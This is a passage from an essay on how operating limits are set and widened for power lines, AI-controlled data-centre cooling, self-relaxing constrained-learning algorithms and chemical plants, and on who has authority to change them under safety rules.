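Some line limits are lower than they need to be for most of the year. Current heats a wire, and a hot wire stretches and sags towards the ground. Engineers set a maximum temperature for the wire and calculate how much power it can carry without exceeding that temperature. If they assume hot weather all year, the line carries less than it safely could in cold weather.

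As a rough example, suppose a wire is allowed to reach 100 °C, and does so when it carries 1,000 MW in 40 °C air. The heat produced in the wire rises with the square of the current, and the heat it loses to the air is roughly proportional to the temperature difference between them. When the air is at 10 °C, the difference is 90 degrees instead of 60, so the wire can lose 1.5 times as much heat and carry √1.5 times as much current, or about 1,220 MW.

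Unlike most of the changes in the earlier cases, the formula that raises the limit on a cold day also lowers it on a hot one, to about 960 MW when the air reaches 45 °C. The maximum wire temperature never changes, whereas raising the furnace's temperature limit from 560 to 570 °C would make the steel hotter.

MISO operates the grid in much of the central United States. Its independent monitor, Potomac Economics, has long criticised line owners there for supplying ratings that are too conservative, in part because many did not adjust them for air temperature. The owners' caution is understandable, because a higher rating mostly saves money for electricity buyers, while the owner has to repair a damaged line. The manager of the invented furnace had the opposite incentives.

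FERC's Order No. 881, issued in December 2021, made temperature-adjusted ratings compulsory for short-term use of the grid. The ratings must follow the hourly forecast of air temperature and account for the lack of sunlight at night. They do not have to include wind, which can cool a wire considerably but is harder to predict along a whole line. The order set a deadline of July 2025, and several grid operators asked for more time.

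Operators also have to get the new ratings into the market software, and a limit that changes every hour is useful only if each new value arrives in time. In 2009, CAISO already had temperature-adjusted ratings for certain lines, but it listed them among the lines whose limits the market generally did not enforce. The method also depends on good forecasts, since a rating calculated for 10 °C is too high if the afternoon reaches 20 °C.

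### Spain's higher voltage limit

European rules give Spain a standing exception that lets it run its 400-kilovolt grid at up to 435 kilovolts, while most of continental Europe normally stays at or below 420. The exception does not involve a dispatch optimizer. If a power station's protection disconnects it at 440 kilovolts, the Spanish limit leaves a gap of 5 kilovolts instead of 20.

On 28 April 2025, generators in Spain disconnected one after another as the voltage rose, and Spain and mainland Portugal lost power. A smaller gap between the voltage limit and the level at which power stations trip gives operators less time to bring the voltage down. The exception allowing voltages above 420 kilovolts is therefore a plausible contributor to the blackout, but the size of the gap alone doesn't prove that a 420-kilovolt limit would have prevented it.

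## Google's data-centre cooling: limits set narrow and meant to widen

In 2018, Google announced that it had deliberately confined its data-centre cooling controller to a narrow range and would widen that range later. It published neither the range nor a rule for widening it, whereas CAISO publishes the price at which its software may exceed a limit. Google said the controller was already operating safely and dependably, so the case raises the question of what should justify a wider limit when nothing has gone wrong.

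### From advice to direct control

Computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which data centres remove with chillers (large refrigeration machines), pumps, fans and cooling towers. In 2016, Google and DeepMind, its British AI subsidiary, introduced a system that recommended settings for this equipment. They had trained neural networks (programs that learn patterns from examples) on records from thousands of sensors. One group of networks predicted the building's energy efficiency. Two other groups predicted its temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system would not recommend settings that would break an operating limit. Staff checked each recommendation and carried it out themselves.

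Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that operators had learned useful practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines, but found the manual work too laborious and wanted the savings without it. The Google operator Dan Fuenffinger adds in VentureBeat's *Google puts AI in charge of data center cooling systems* (2018) that automation allowed finer and more frequent adjustments with fewer mistakes. The wish to avoid manual work seems to fit Rasmussen's effort gradient. It changed no temperature limit, but it helped remove the need for a person to approve each action.

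The new system applied its own decisions in a repeating cycle:

1. Every five minutes, software in the cloud collects readings from the data centre's sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature.
3. The software rejects actions that would break a safety constraint and actions whose results it cannot predict confidently.
4. It chooses the action that should use the least energy and sends it to the data centre.
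5. The local control system checks the action against its own constraints before carrying it out.

Data-centre operators defined the safety constraints in the cloud, and Gamble and Gao write that operators keep full control of the operating boundaries. Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the site to conventional rules. If the AI violates a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.

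Checking every action twice protects the site from a corrupted instruction or a fault in the cloud software, but not from a limit that somebody has set too high in both places.

### What the savings figures measure

Google reported that its 2016 system cut cooling energy by up to 40%, which it equated to a 15% cut in power usage effectiveness (PUE) overhead. PUE is a building's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, and the overhead is the amount above 1. In a building with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower the PUE to 1.17 and reduce total electricity use by 2.5%.

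Gamble and Gao measured the 2018 system by the electricity needed for each ton of cooling, where a ton means removing heat at about 3.5 kilowatts. That figure was about 12% lower at launch than before AI control, and about 30% lower nine months later. A plant that had needed 0.50 kilowatts per ton would have needed 0.44 at launch and 0.35 after nine months. Savings from the earlier advisory system were measured differently, so the 30% does not show that direct control saved less.

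Google published all these figures itself and attributed the rise from 12% to 30% to more data. Training examples grew from roughly 12 million to more than 80 million over the period, but they would have accumulated whatever caused the improvement. Weather may also have contributed, since the graph runs from September to July and Fuenffinger praised the system for using winter weather to produce colder water. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, saw savings rise during a similar experiment and suggested more data, software fixes and cooler autumn weather as possible reasons. Wider limits could also raise savings, though Gamble and Gao describe the widening at Google as still to come.

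### A planned direction without published steps

Gamble and Gao write that they had "purposefully constrained the system's optimisation boundaries to a narrower operating regime", accepting smaller energy savings to put safety and reliability first. The boundaries would "be expanded as the technology matures", which would save more energy.

They do not define maturity or say how far the boundaries would move, who would approve each step or what result would stop the process. By contrast, some laws allow pre-approved changes only if they are described in advance. Luo and colleagues, who built on the Google system four years later, do not report any change to its boundaries.

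Outsiders know little even about the type of controller. Without a public primary source, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's data-centre cooling as confirmed reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trying actions and observing the results. Luo and colleagues provide some evidence that Google's system uses it, since they describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to Google's.

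Google's "optimisation boundaries" could mean the optimizer's limits alone or also the local system's constraints. On the invented furnace, an operator can raise the limit from 560 to 565 °C without changing the engineers' bound. Google could similarly give its optimizer more room while the local constraints still block anything beyond them. Widening the local constraints as well would be a much bigger decision. The phrase suggests the smaller change, but Gamble and Gao do not rule out the larger one.

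### Writing limits down for the first time

Luo and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, adapted the method to two sites: a university's chiller plant and a complex of shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. For three months at each site, the program and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. After allowing for weather and cooling demand, the researchers found that the program saved about 9% of energy at the university and 13% at the complex.

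The facility managers could tell whether a situation was acceptable when they saw it, but they had never needed to write every limit as a formula. Together with Trane and the researchers, they produced 59 constraints on the program's actions and 24 on measurements such as water temperature. The program can always obey limits on its own settings, but it has to predict the water temperature correctly to keep it within limits.

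To allow for errors, the program uses ten neural networks and treats disagreement between them as uncertainty. It adds one standard deviation of their predictions to the average and compares the total with an upper limit. Suppose the limit is 45 °F and the networks predict a peak of 44.7 °F on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The total is 45.2, so the program rejects the action. If more training reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, the total is 44.9, and the program accepts the same action. The water now runs closer to its limit, but a log of limit changes would not show this because nobody has changed the limit.

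The researchers and Trane also revised the limits themselves, for three reasons:

- Some constraints conflicted, so no action satisfied all of them and the program had to hand control back.
- Some were so tight that both controllers violated them.
- Several times, the old controller took an action that the constraints denied to the new program, which would otherwise have taken it too.

The last of these is a fairly good reason to relax a limit, because the plant has already operated that way. But the old controller may have taken the action only occasionally. Like the furnace's short temperature peaks, occasional use is weak evidence that the plant can run that way all the time.

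Luo and colleagues describe the program running right up to one limit as it kept the supply water as warm as possible. The limit was 45 °F on a master sensor. A chiller's own sensor read 2 °F higher, so the program learned to set the chiller to 47 °F. They present this as a useful correction for poor calibration, which it was if the master sensor was accurate. If that sensor was reading 2 °F too low, the water was really at 47 °F, over the limit, even though the reading was within it. The controller at Taum Sauk received false readings from its pressure sensors in much the same way.

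Trane's staff had to flip a switch before the program could take control, and again after any fallback to the old controller. Their authority over the limits is less clear. Luo and colleagues write that they relaxed constraints together with Trane, but they do not list the old and new values or name the person who approved each change. Their experiments were also too short to show how much any one modification contributed to the savings.

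The researchers also did not manage to replace the limits with penalties for violating them. Small violations of some temperature limits were acceptable, but the researchers found it very hard to get specific penalty values for them. CAISO's dispatch software depends on such values.

### More cooling units under the same temperature limit

A more recent deployment instead increased the number of cooling units the controller ran. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a controller during 2024 in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. The operator at first let them control only 4 of the 11 cooling units in a room. After those tests went well, they moved to 6 and then to all the units.

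Zhan and colleagues measured the ratio between the energy used by the cooling units and the energy used by the servers. It improved by 14% to 18% in the first tests, in May, and by 20% to 21% in the last tests that autumn, when the controller ran every unit. They report no change to the 25 °C limit on the temperature of the air supplied to the servers and no violations in more than 2,000 hours. A company that took part in the research also helped to fund it.

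The stages limited the damage a bad controller could do, since conventional controls still ran seven units when the program ran four. Controlling more units also had an advantage over raising the temperature limit, because it increased the savings without making the room hotter.

If violations occur independently and at a constant rate, the 2,000 hours without one rule out, at 95% confidence, only rates above about 13 a year. The air also stayed well below 25 °C, so the record provides little evidence about what happens at the limit and none about 26 °C.

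Zhan and colleagues enforce the limit partly through a penalty in the program's objective. For each temperature sensor, the penalty is a weight multiplied by ln(1 + e^(T − L)), where T is the air temperature and L is the limit. With L at 25 °C, the weight is multiplied by 0.13 at 23 °C, 0.69 at 25 °C and 2.13 at 27 °C. Halving the weight would tend to make the controller run the room warmer, while the documented limit stayed at 25 °C. The data centre's operator decides how many units the program controls, but whoever sets the weight also has some authority over the limit.

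### What would justify one more degree

More data from inside a limit does not necessarily help predict what happens beyond it. Lazic, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control*, faced a version of this problem with a controller for the fans and water valves of a Google server floor. They trained one model on a week of ordinary records and another on three hours in which they varied the fan and valve settings randomly within a safe range. The first model had 56 times as much data, but the second controlled the floor at lower cost, because the old controllers had hardly varied the settings.

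They set the safe range from settings previously used on the data-centre floor. Where no such history exists, they suggest starting with a conservative range and gradually expanding it, much as Gamble and Gao planned. Neither group gives criteria for the expansion steps.

Their tests also suggest that little of the saving may depend on running closer to a limit. The new controller cut costs by about 6% when it had the same temperature target as the old controllers, measured where air left the cooling units. When it controlled the air at the servers directly, it saved about 9%, which the researchers attribute partly to slightly higher operating values. Those values therefore account for perhaps three percentage points at most. This estimate is rough because each test lasted only about a day.

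To raise a limit from 25 to 26 °C, engineers would need to know what happens when cooling fails. Suppose servers start shutting down at 35 °C and a room without cooling warms by 1 °C a minute. A room at 25 °C would reach that temperature in ten minutes. If backup cooling takes six minutes to start, staff have four minutes to spare, or three at the higher limit. Whether three is enough depends on how fast the room warms at full load and how slowly the backup might start. Staff may not learn either from a year of normal operation at 25 °C, but they could measure them by switching off the cooling in a planned test.

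Engineers can do some of the work without risking a live room:

- *LC-Opt* (2025) proposes a "shadow mode", in which a controller receives live readings and computes decisions that nobody carries out. This can show that it would have requested 26 °C, but the room never reaches 26 °C.
- Meta (2022) tests controllers in a simulator because an error in a live data centre could cause a loss of power. Meta later reported 20% less fan energy and 4% less water at a pilot region.
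- *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse* (2026) proposes testing each candidate controller against temperature and power limits in a digital twin, a simulated copy of the data centre.

Engineers can safely simulate temperatures above the limit, but if they have calibrated the simulator only with records from below 25 °C, its results at 26 °C are also an extrapolation. The engineers still need to run a supervised test in the real room, ready to restore the old limit.

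### Staged trust or built-in drift

On a favourable reading, Google planned to widen a new controller's limits gradually as it proved reliable. Google knew less about the system in 2018 than it would after several years, so it set narrow limits to keep early mistakes small and acknowledged that they reduced energy savings. If conventional controls had already run the equipment safely across a wider range, letting the AI use that range would not cross any established safety limit. Normalization of deviance would then be the wrong term, because nobody had treated the wider range as a deviation. Keeping the first limits forever would also waste electricity for no clear benefit.

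The plan can be read unfavourably because Gamble and Gao mention expanding the boundaries but not narrowing them again. If "mature" comes to mean that nothing has gone wrong lately, every quiet month becomes a reason to expand the boundaries further. Management would then have approved Rasmussen's migration from the start.

The 2018 announcement fits both readings. Google's stated reasons for starting with narrow limits support the first, but without criteria for widening them, nobody outside the company can tell whether the later steps fit that reading. Google's internal records could settle much of the question.

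| Record | More consistent with staged trust | More consistent with drift |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria for widening | Written before the results came in | Written afterwards, or missing |
| Evidence for each step | Failure tests at the proposed limit | Months without a violation at the old one |
| Timing | Soon after a test | Soon after a missed energy target |
| Rejected or reversed steps | Some, with reasons | None, even after poor test results |
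| Local constraints | Unchanged, or reviewed separately | Raised together with those in the cloud |

The dates would be especially useful, because people can decide to save more energy first and write a convincing technical reason afterward. A lack of rejected steps would be weaker evidence on its own, since a careful team might propose only changes likely to pass.

The records would also have to include the controller's safety margin and penalty weights. Otherwise, an auditor could see the same 25 °C limit on every date and not notice that the room had become warmer.

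## Algorithms that relax their own constraints

Google left it to people to widen its controller's limits. Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Stuttgart have developed a training method in which the program determines how far to relax each constraint. A person sets the original limit and a penalty for departing from it, and the program looks for the best compromise between that penalty and better performance.

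### How a multiplier finds the price of a constraint

Constrained learning trains a program to do one task well while meeting separate requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for every group of users. Chamon and Ribeiro (2020), in *Probably Approximately Correct Constrained Learning*, developed a theory of how well such training carries over to new data.

The usual method gives each constraint a multiplier, a penalty rate that changes during training. The program alternates between improving its performance at the current penalties and adjusting the multipliers. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that a multiplier tends to rise while its constraint is violated and to fall while it is satisfied.

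On the invented furnace, the multiplier would be a charge in dollars an hour for each degree above 560 °C. An extra tonne of feed earns $5 and heats the furnace by half a degree. With the multiplier at $8, that tonne incurs a $4 penalty, so the program adds feed, the temperature passes the limit and the multiplier rises. At $12 the penalty is $6, so the program cuts the feed. The earnings and the penalty balance only at $10, the shadow price. The final multiplier therefore measures how much the constraint reduces performance. *Value constrained model-free continuous control* (2019) describes it similarly, as the trade-off between reward and cost that the training was meant to find.

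This fails when the constraints conflict, because at least one is always violated. The multipliers then never settle, and the result depends on where someone caps them or when someone stops the training.

### Adding a cost for relaxation

Hounie, Ribeiro and Chamon (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Learning*, let the program change the limits as well. The name comes from ecology, where resilient systems adapt to disruption by changing how they operate. With a single constraint, the problem is:

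- minimize f(θ) + h(u)
- subject to g(θ) ≤ u
- and u ≥ 0

Here θ stands for the settings the program can adjust, f for its error on the main task and g for the amount by which it exceeds the original limit. The relaxation u is how far the limit moves, and h is the penalty a person has assigned to moving it. The penalty must start at zero and rise with u at a rate that never decreases.

Each round of training has three updates:

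1. The program adjusts θ to reduce its error plus the current penalties.
2. It increases u if the multiplier is higher than the cost of relaxing a little further, and decreases u if the multiplier is lower.
3. It raises the multiplier if g is above u, and lowers it if g is below.

The relaxation stops changing when its marginal cost equals the multiplier, that is, when h′(u) = λ. In the furnace example, f is the negative of the profit and λ is $10 an hour per °C. If h(u) = u² dollars an hour, the marginal cost is 2u. Setting 2u = 10 gives u = 5, so the limit rises by 5 °C to 565 °C. This adds $50 an hour in profit at an assigned cost of $25, for a net gain of $25. A move of 4 °C or 6 °C would gain $24.

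*A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* (2026) shows that for any quadratic cost (β/2)u², the relaxation is the multiplier divided by β. A very small relaxation adds almost nothing to the cost, so the program always moves an active limit at least slightly. The limit also depends on market prices. If the profit on a tonne of feed rises from $5 to $7, the shadow price becomes $14 and the limit moves to 567 °C, even though the steel has not changed.

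Other choices of the relaxation cost h reproduce familiar methods. If h is always zero, the constraint disappears, and if h is infinite for any relaxation, the original limit is absolute. A linear h is equivalent to a fixed penalty per unit of violation, much like CAISO's penalty prices.

### Who lost accuracy in a shared image classifier

In one experiment, Hounie and colleagues used federated learning, in which several clients (hospitals, for example) train one model together while each keeps its own data. The model had to classify images under the constraint that no client's error could exceed the average by more than a small fixed amount.

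The constraint was hardest to meet for clients with many images of the rarer kinds, and the program relaxed it most for them. The baseline was an earlier method that had the same constraint but did not relax it, and instead capped any multiplier that grew too large.

Hounie and colleagues ranked the clients by accuracy under each method, then compared clients of equal rank. The gains and losses below are in percentage points of accuracy.

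| Images | Imbalance ratio | Ranks that improved | Largest gain | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 10 | 77% | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR10 | 20 | 79% | 2.1 | 9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 10 | 92% | 4.8 | 23.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 20 | 94% | 2.6 | 19.4 |

Most clients gained a little and a few lost a lot. In every row, the largest loss was more than four times the largest gain. Hounie and colleagues say that the method should "sacrifice the performance of outliers" for the majority, but the constraint was meant to protect outliers.

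On new images, some clients exceeded the limit by more under the strict method than under the relaxed one, which suggests that a requirement can be too strict for the training data to support.

### A robot with an impossible schedule

*Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2024) extended the method to reinforcement learning. In one test, a simulated robot on a 10 × 10 grid had to spend as much time as possible in a main area while meeting minimum scores for two others, A and B.

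Each step in the main area or in A earned 1 point, and each step in B earned 1.2. Each step counted for 10% less than the one before, so a robot that spent all its time in A would score 10, and one that spent all its time in B would score 12. The minimum scores were 7 for A and 9 for B. Scoring 7 in A takes 70% of the robot's discounted time and scoring 9 in B takes 75%, so no robot could meet both minimums.

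The baseline was the same algorithm without the relaxation step, and its robot never monitored the main area. With relaxation, the robot covered all three areas and scored higher on its main task.

The penalty for relaxation was 0.08 times the sum of the squared reductions in the two minimum scores. A rough calculation suggests that if the robot could move between areas instantly, the best compromise would cut the minimum for A from 7 to about 0.8 and the minimum for B from 9 to about 3.8, and the robot would spend about 61% of its time in the main area. With any coefficient above about 0.19, it would spend no time there. Real travel times would change these figures, but multiplying the hand-chosen coefficient by less than two and a half can still stop the robot from doing its main job.

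Ding and colleagues also found that the simpler of their two algorithms kept oscillating when the penalty for relaxing constraints was low, while a more elaborate version settled. This oscillation only makes the curves untidy in an experiment, but on a live furnace it would move the temperature limit itself up and down.

### Searching for a margin inside a fixed limit

A safety back-off is the distance a controller keeps from a limit, such as the few degrees furnace operators leave for fluctuations. Automatic tuning of a back-off resembles relaxing a constraint, but it aims to adjust that distance without changing the limit.

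In *MPC Controller Tuning using Bayesian Optimization Techniques*, Lu, Kumar and Zavala (2020) studied a university campus's heating and cooling plant, which stores hot and chilled water in tanks. Errors in the demand forecast can make a tank overflow or run dry, so the controller keeps a reserve of both water and empty space in each tank. The researchers used Bayesian optimization, which chooses each trial based on the results of earlier ones, to search for the reserve sizes that minimized the yearly cost.

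The best settings were near 40% for chilled water and 20% for hot water, so the controller would normally keep the chilled tank between 40% and 60% full. That is a much wider margin than someone trying to run the plant cheaply might expect. The search needed 13 trials, while a coarse grid of every combination took 81 simulations. However, the search took its costs from a surface fitted to those 81 simulations, so the result is better evidence that the search works than of how much a real plant would save.

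Hirt, Höhl and colleagues, in *Learning Model Predictive Control Parameters via Bayesian Optimization for Battery Fast Charging*, applied the same kind of search to a simulated battery with a limit of 4.2 volts. The controller's model of the battery was wrong by up to 50% in places, and its first run exceeded the limit. Tuning how far the controller backed off from the limit prevented this but slowed charging. When the search corrected part of the model instead, the battery reached full charge about ten minutes sooner than with the tuned back-off, but more of the trial runs during the search exceeded the limit.

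The difference between the two approaches is not absolute. The search by Hirt and colleagues scored each run by adding a penalty for excess voltage to a much smaller one for slow charging. If the penalty for slow charging were large enough, the search could rank a run that exceeded 4.2 volts above a slower one that did not. The method in *Safe Learning-Based Optimization of Model Predictive Control* (2024), a paper also about battery charging, comes closer to relaxing limits because it can weaken the penalties on soft constraints in selected operating conditions.

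### The case for a stated cost

The best argument for resilient learning is that somebody has to compromise when the requirements cannot all be met, and people often discover the conflict only after training. *Loss Shaping Constraints for Long-Term Time Series Forecasting* (2024) makes this point about forecasts that must meet an error target at every future time step. In *Learning Resilient Radio Resource Management Policies With Graph Neural Networks*, NaderiAlizadeh (2024) warns that enforcing performance constraints in wireless networks can be catastrophic under some conditions. The engineers who wrote limits for the chillers in the DeepMind and Trane experiments also found that some of the limits conflicted.

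Without a stated penalty for relaxing constraints, engineers still compromise on them, either by capping a multiplier or by trying one limit after another until the results look acceptable. Hounie and colleagues replace this with a formula that anyone can read and dispute. The formula also concentrates the relaxation on the constraints that are hardest to meet, which a single looser limit for all of them would not do.

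An explicit h could guard against gradual drift, because the program always measures the relaxation from the original limit. Running at 565 °C costs the same $25 an hour on the hundredth day as on the first. This protection fails if somebody adopts 565 °C as the new starting point, because the cost then restarts at zero and the same formula moves the limit to 570 °C.

### Authority passes to whoever chooses the cost

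With this method, the person who chooses h largely determines the final limit, even if someone else signed off on 560 °C. For example, replacing u² with u²/2 doubles the relaxation from 5 °C to 10 °C.

For the furnace, h should equal the extra expected loss from hotter tubes. If each 5 °C triples the risk of failure, u² happens to approximate that loss fairly well. At 565 °C it gives a cost of about $219,000 a year, compared with an extra expected loss of $200,000. The exact curve for tripling would put the limit at about 566 °C, and the curve for doubling would put it at 570 °C, where the downstream unit is full. The method doesn't settle the old argument over whether the risk doubles or triples, because it needs one of those answers as an input to compute a limit.

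Hounie et al. and Ding et al. used quadratic formulas for their costs and varied the coefficient to show the trade-off. They did not base the costs on estimates of harm. That is reasonable in a study of algorithms, but an engineer who copied the formula into a plant would be using a coefficient with no physical meaning.

A mistake in h also affects more decisions than a mistaken approval. Suppose someone enters the furnace's profit per day but the cost of relaxation per hour. The shadow price becomes $240, and the formula gives a relaxation of 120 °C. If the downstream unit had room, the limit would rise to 680 °C, well above the 600 °C that the designer vouched for. The program would repeat the error at every update, and no supervisor would see a request to approve. However, a reviewer could correct a bad formula permanently, which is harder to do with the habits of several managers.

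In both resilient-learning papers, the algorithms relax their constraints during training. An operator could end training, inspect the proposed limit and lock it before the program controls anything. The objection is much stronger against a system that keeps adjusting its limits while it runs.

### A hard outer bound

A simple remedy is to cap the relaxation. On the furnace, engineers already bar operators from entering a limit above 565 °C, and the same bound could apply to the program. When the shadow price rises to $14, the formula gives 567 °C, but the limit stops at 565 °C. The bound then has a shadow price of $4 an hour per degree, so there is now pressure to raise the engineers' bound.

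Changing the formula can also help. With h(u) = 12u + u², the first degree of relaxation is no longer nearly free, so the limit stays at 560 °C until the shadow price exceeds $12. Engineers can also bar the algorithm from relaxing constraints that protect people, as they did with the flooding limit in constraint tuning.

Capping u in the software does not guarantee that the furnace stays within the cap. Elenter, Chamon and Ribeiro (2024) note in *Near-Optimal Solutions of Constrained Learning Problems* that the usual multiplier-based training cannot guarantee a result that satisfies its constraints. The outer bound therefore needs separate enforcement, such as an interlock that the learning program cannot change.

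*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) derives a stronger guarantee, that in a simulated cleaning task a hard cap on a measured cost also bounds how well the program does at its true objective. The proof depends on a relationship specific to that simulation, and the experiments used a fixed penalty, so the paper leaves a hard constraint for later work. An engineer would have to establish a similar relationship between measured temperature and tube damage before relying on such a bound.

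### Where the methods have been used

Work from 2026 applies resilient learning to training AI models. *A Constrained Optimization Perspective of Unrolled Transformers* requires each layer of a neural network to reduce the previous layer's error by a set fraction. It also describes a version that lets some layers miss this target in exchange for a penalty. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) fine-tunes language models with a separate constraint for each training example, and relaxes a constraint more when enforcing it would do more harm to the training objective.

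A mistaken relaxation in that setting produces a worse model, which its developers can test before anyone uses it. The experiments closest to physical control also ran on computers. Ding and colleagues ran their robots in online notebooks, and the campus plant and the battery were simulations. None of these experiments tested how a self-relaxing limit behaves on live infrastructure, where a sensor can drift or a coefficient can go out of date while the program is still using it.

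## Who may change a limit

Resilient learning gives control of a limit to whoever writes the cost formula. In an ordinary plant, laws and engineering standards govern how people may change a limit. Most set out a detailed procedure but let the company decide who may make the change. The board that investigated the loss of the space shuttle Columbia wanted a stricter rule that barred anyone responsible for schedule or cost from granting a waiver.

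### What American law asks of a refinery

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates American plants that handle large amounts of toxic, explosive or flammable chemicals. OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* requires the employer to document safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature and pressure, and to evaluate what would happen outside them. The operating procedures must also include operating limits and the steps for correcting or avoiding a deviation from them.

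Before changing the process, the employer must follow a written management-of-change procedure, unless the change only replaces something with an equivalent. The procedure has to address five matters:

1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any modifications to the operating procedures
4. how long the change will be needed
5. the authorization it requires

OSHA lets the employer decide who must approve a change. A refinery could name its production manager as the only approver and still comply, as long as its procedure covered the other required items. The rules for the hazard analysis of a whole process are stricter. A team that includes at least one employee with experience of that process must carry out the analysis, and a team must revalidate it at least every five years. A limit that was poorly reviewed when it was changed could therefore stay in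 force for years before a team had to examine it.

The standard does not specify whether an operator needs a review to move a limit within the documented range. In its accompanying guidance, which is not binding, OSHA writes that operators must have flexibility within the established parameters and that any operation outside them requires review and approval. Under that guidance, if the invented furnace's procedures give 565 °C as its highest operating temperature, an operator may raise the limit from 560 to 564 °C without a review, but not to 567 °C.

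But the same guidance also lists "changes in operating conditions to improve yield or quality" among the possible causes of a change in process technology, which does need review. Raising the furnace's limit to 564 °C to earn another $40 an hour arguably fits that description. The more sensible reading is that adjustments inside the range need no review because somebody has already reviewed the range. That reasoning holds only if the reviewers assumed an optimizer might keep the furnace at 565 °C all year.

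### The limits that protect equipment from slow damage

Refineries use a separate term, "integrity operating windows", for limits meant to prevent slow wear. API RP 584, the American Petroleum Institute's recommended practice on them, sorts these limits by how quickly staff must respond. Staff must act immediately when a critical limit is exceeded, and within a set time when a standard limit is exceeded. Engineers use informational limits mainly to track longer-term trends.

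Ian Clarke, a risk engineer at the insurer Swiss Re, has visited plants for nearly 25 years. In *Common Failures in Management of Change* (2019), he writes that most of them keep controlled lists of alarm settings, which staff can change only after a review. He finds the control of integrity operating windows at most sites "nowhere near as stringent", and writes that the panel operator can often change them with only nominal referral to anyone else. One of his examples is furnace tubes, whose life can shorten drastically even slightly above the recommended temperature.

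As with the furnace at the start of this account, the limit most worth widening is also the one that plants guard least, probably because exceeding it by 5 °C sets off no alarm and does no visible harm that week.

### Deviations that nobody planned

Management of change is easiest to apply when somebody proposes a change and fills in a form. At the Equilon refinery in Anacortes, Washington, in 1998, a storm cut the power to a coking unit, which turns heavy oil into solid coke. Tarry oil solidified in the pipes, so operators could not inject steam into a partly filled drum by the usual route. Workers later opened the drum, believing it had cooled, and six died in the fire that followed.

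Nobody had proposed a change, but the procedures no longer covered the condition of the process. In its 2001 bulletin *Management of Change*, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board used the accident to argue that companies should review operational deviations and variances as well as planned changes. Fourteen years later, Torrance's managers reused their variance without such a review.

Staff also have to recognise when a deviation is large enough to need one. An article published by the American Society of Safety Professionals argues that procedures must therefore contain well-defined limits for all common tasks. It also claims that an experienced team could have prevented the Equilon fire, which is plausible but is a judgement made in hindsight.

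Recognising a deviation only helps if people then act on it. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE, 2015) describes two incidents at different kinds of plant where the process had already exceeded safe operating limits and staff had come to accept it. It advises that if the procedure requires a shutdown at a certain value, the plant must always shut down at that value.

A company can also weaken a limit by changing who looks after it. *Management of Organizational Change* (Fairfax, 2009), a memorandum by OSHA's enforcement director, applies the management-of-change rule to reorganisations and staffing changes that may affect a covered process. Bayer had finished replacing its first-line supervisors with self-directed teams two years before the memorandum.

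### Alarms and interlocks

ISA-18.2 in the United States and its international counterpart, IEC 62682, cover alarms. IEC 61511 covers safety instrumented systems, which are interlocks that engineers keep separate from normal control. The table applies these standards and OSHA's rule to the furnace.

| Action | Where the rule comes from | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the alarm from 575 to 580 °C | OSHA and the alarm standards | Management-of-change review first |
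| Shelve the alarm (suppress it for a few hours) | Alarm standards | An operator may do it for a limited time |
| Take the alarm out of service for a repair | Alarm standards | A formal process, with extra requirements for the most important alarms |
| Raise the interlock's trip point from 585 to 590 °C | OSHA and IEC 61511 | Documented review and approval |
| Bypass the interlock while the furnace runs | IEC 61511 | A hazard analysis must show that other measures give enough protection |

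IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022) also has clauses on detecting unauthorized suppression and monitoring alarm settings, which matter because an approval rule cannot catch a change that nobody submitted. Siemens' *Setting a new standard in alarm management* (2021) lists alarm settings that change from one operator to the next among the common problems in control rooms, and attributes them to missing management-of-change procedures. Siemens sells alarm-management products, so it has an interest in this diagnosis, but the problem is easy to check for in a log.

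The alarm standards also leave a lot to the company. ISA-18.2 includes some requirements for managing changes but no specific procedure, according to GlobalSpec's summary of its scope, and local law takes precedence over it. For safety interlocks, the 2004 American version of IEC 61511 requires procedures to "initiate, document, review, implement and approve" changes, as quoted in GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems*. A manager could approve his own proposal under either that list or OSHA's five items.

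IEC 61511 also expects a lock or password on bypass switches. Bayer had a password, but people with supervisor access stayed logged in.

Clarke thinks a bypass should have a start date and an end date, and that more important equipment should require a more senior approver. He worries most about combinations of bypasses that each look harmless on their own. One of his clients had mapped how all its safety systems depended on each other, so staff who isolated one could see which others they had to leave alone. Such a map is one of the few practical solutions to the problem Rasmussen observed, that people cannot see what others have done to the remaining defences.

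OSHA warns that temporary changes tend to become permanent if they are not controlled. In Clarke's experience, a typical time limit is 30 days, and some companies allow one or two extensions. He has often asked about a "temporary" hose and learned that it had been there for months.

### An authority with no schedule to keep

Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven, after insulating foam struck its wing during launch. Foam had broken off on earlier flights, and NASA had come to treat this as acceptable. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the shuttle's managers should not have been able to waive technical requirements while also being responsible for the schedule.

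Its report recommended an independent technical authority responsible for the requirements. Only this authority could grant waivers. It would also keep the hazard reports, check readiness for launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. Mulloy waived his own launch constraint six times, which he could not have done under this plan.

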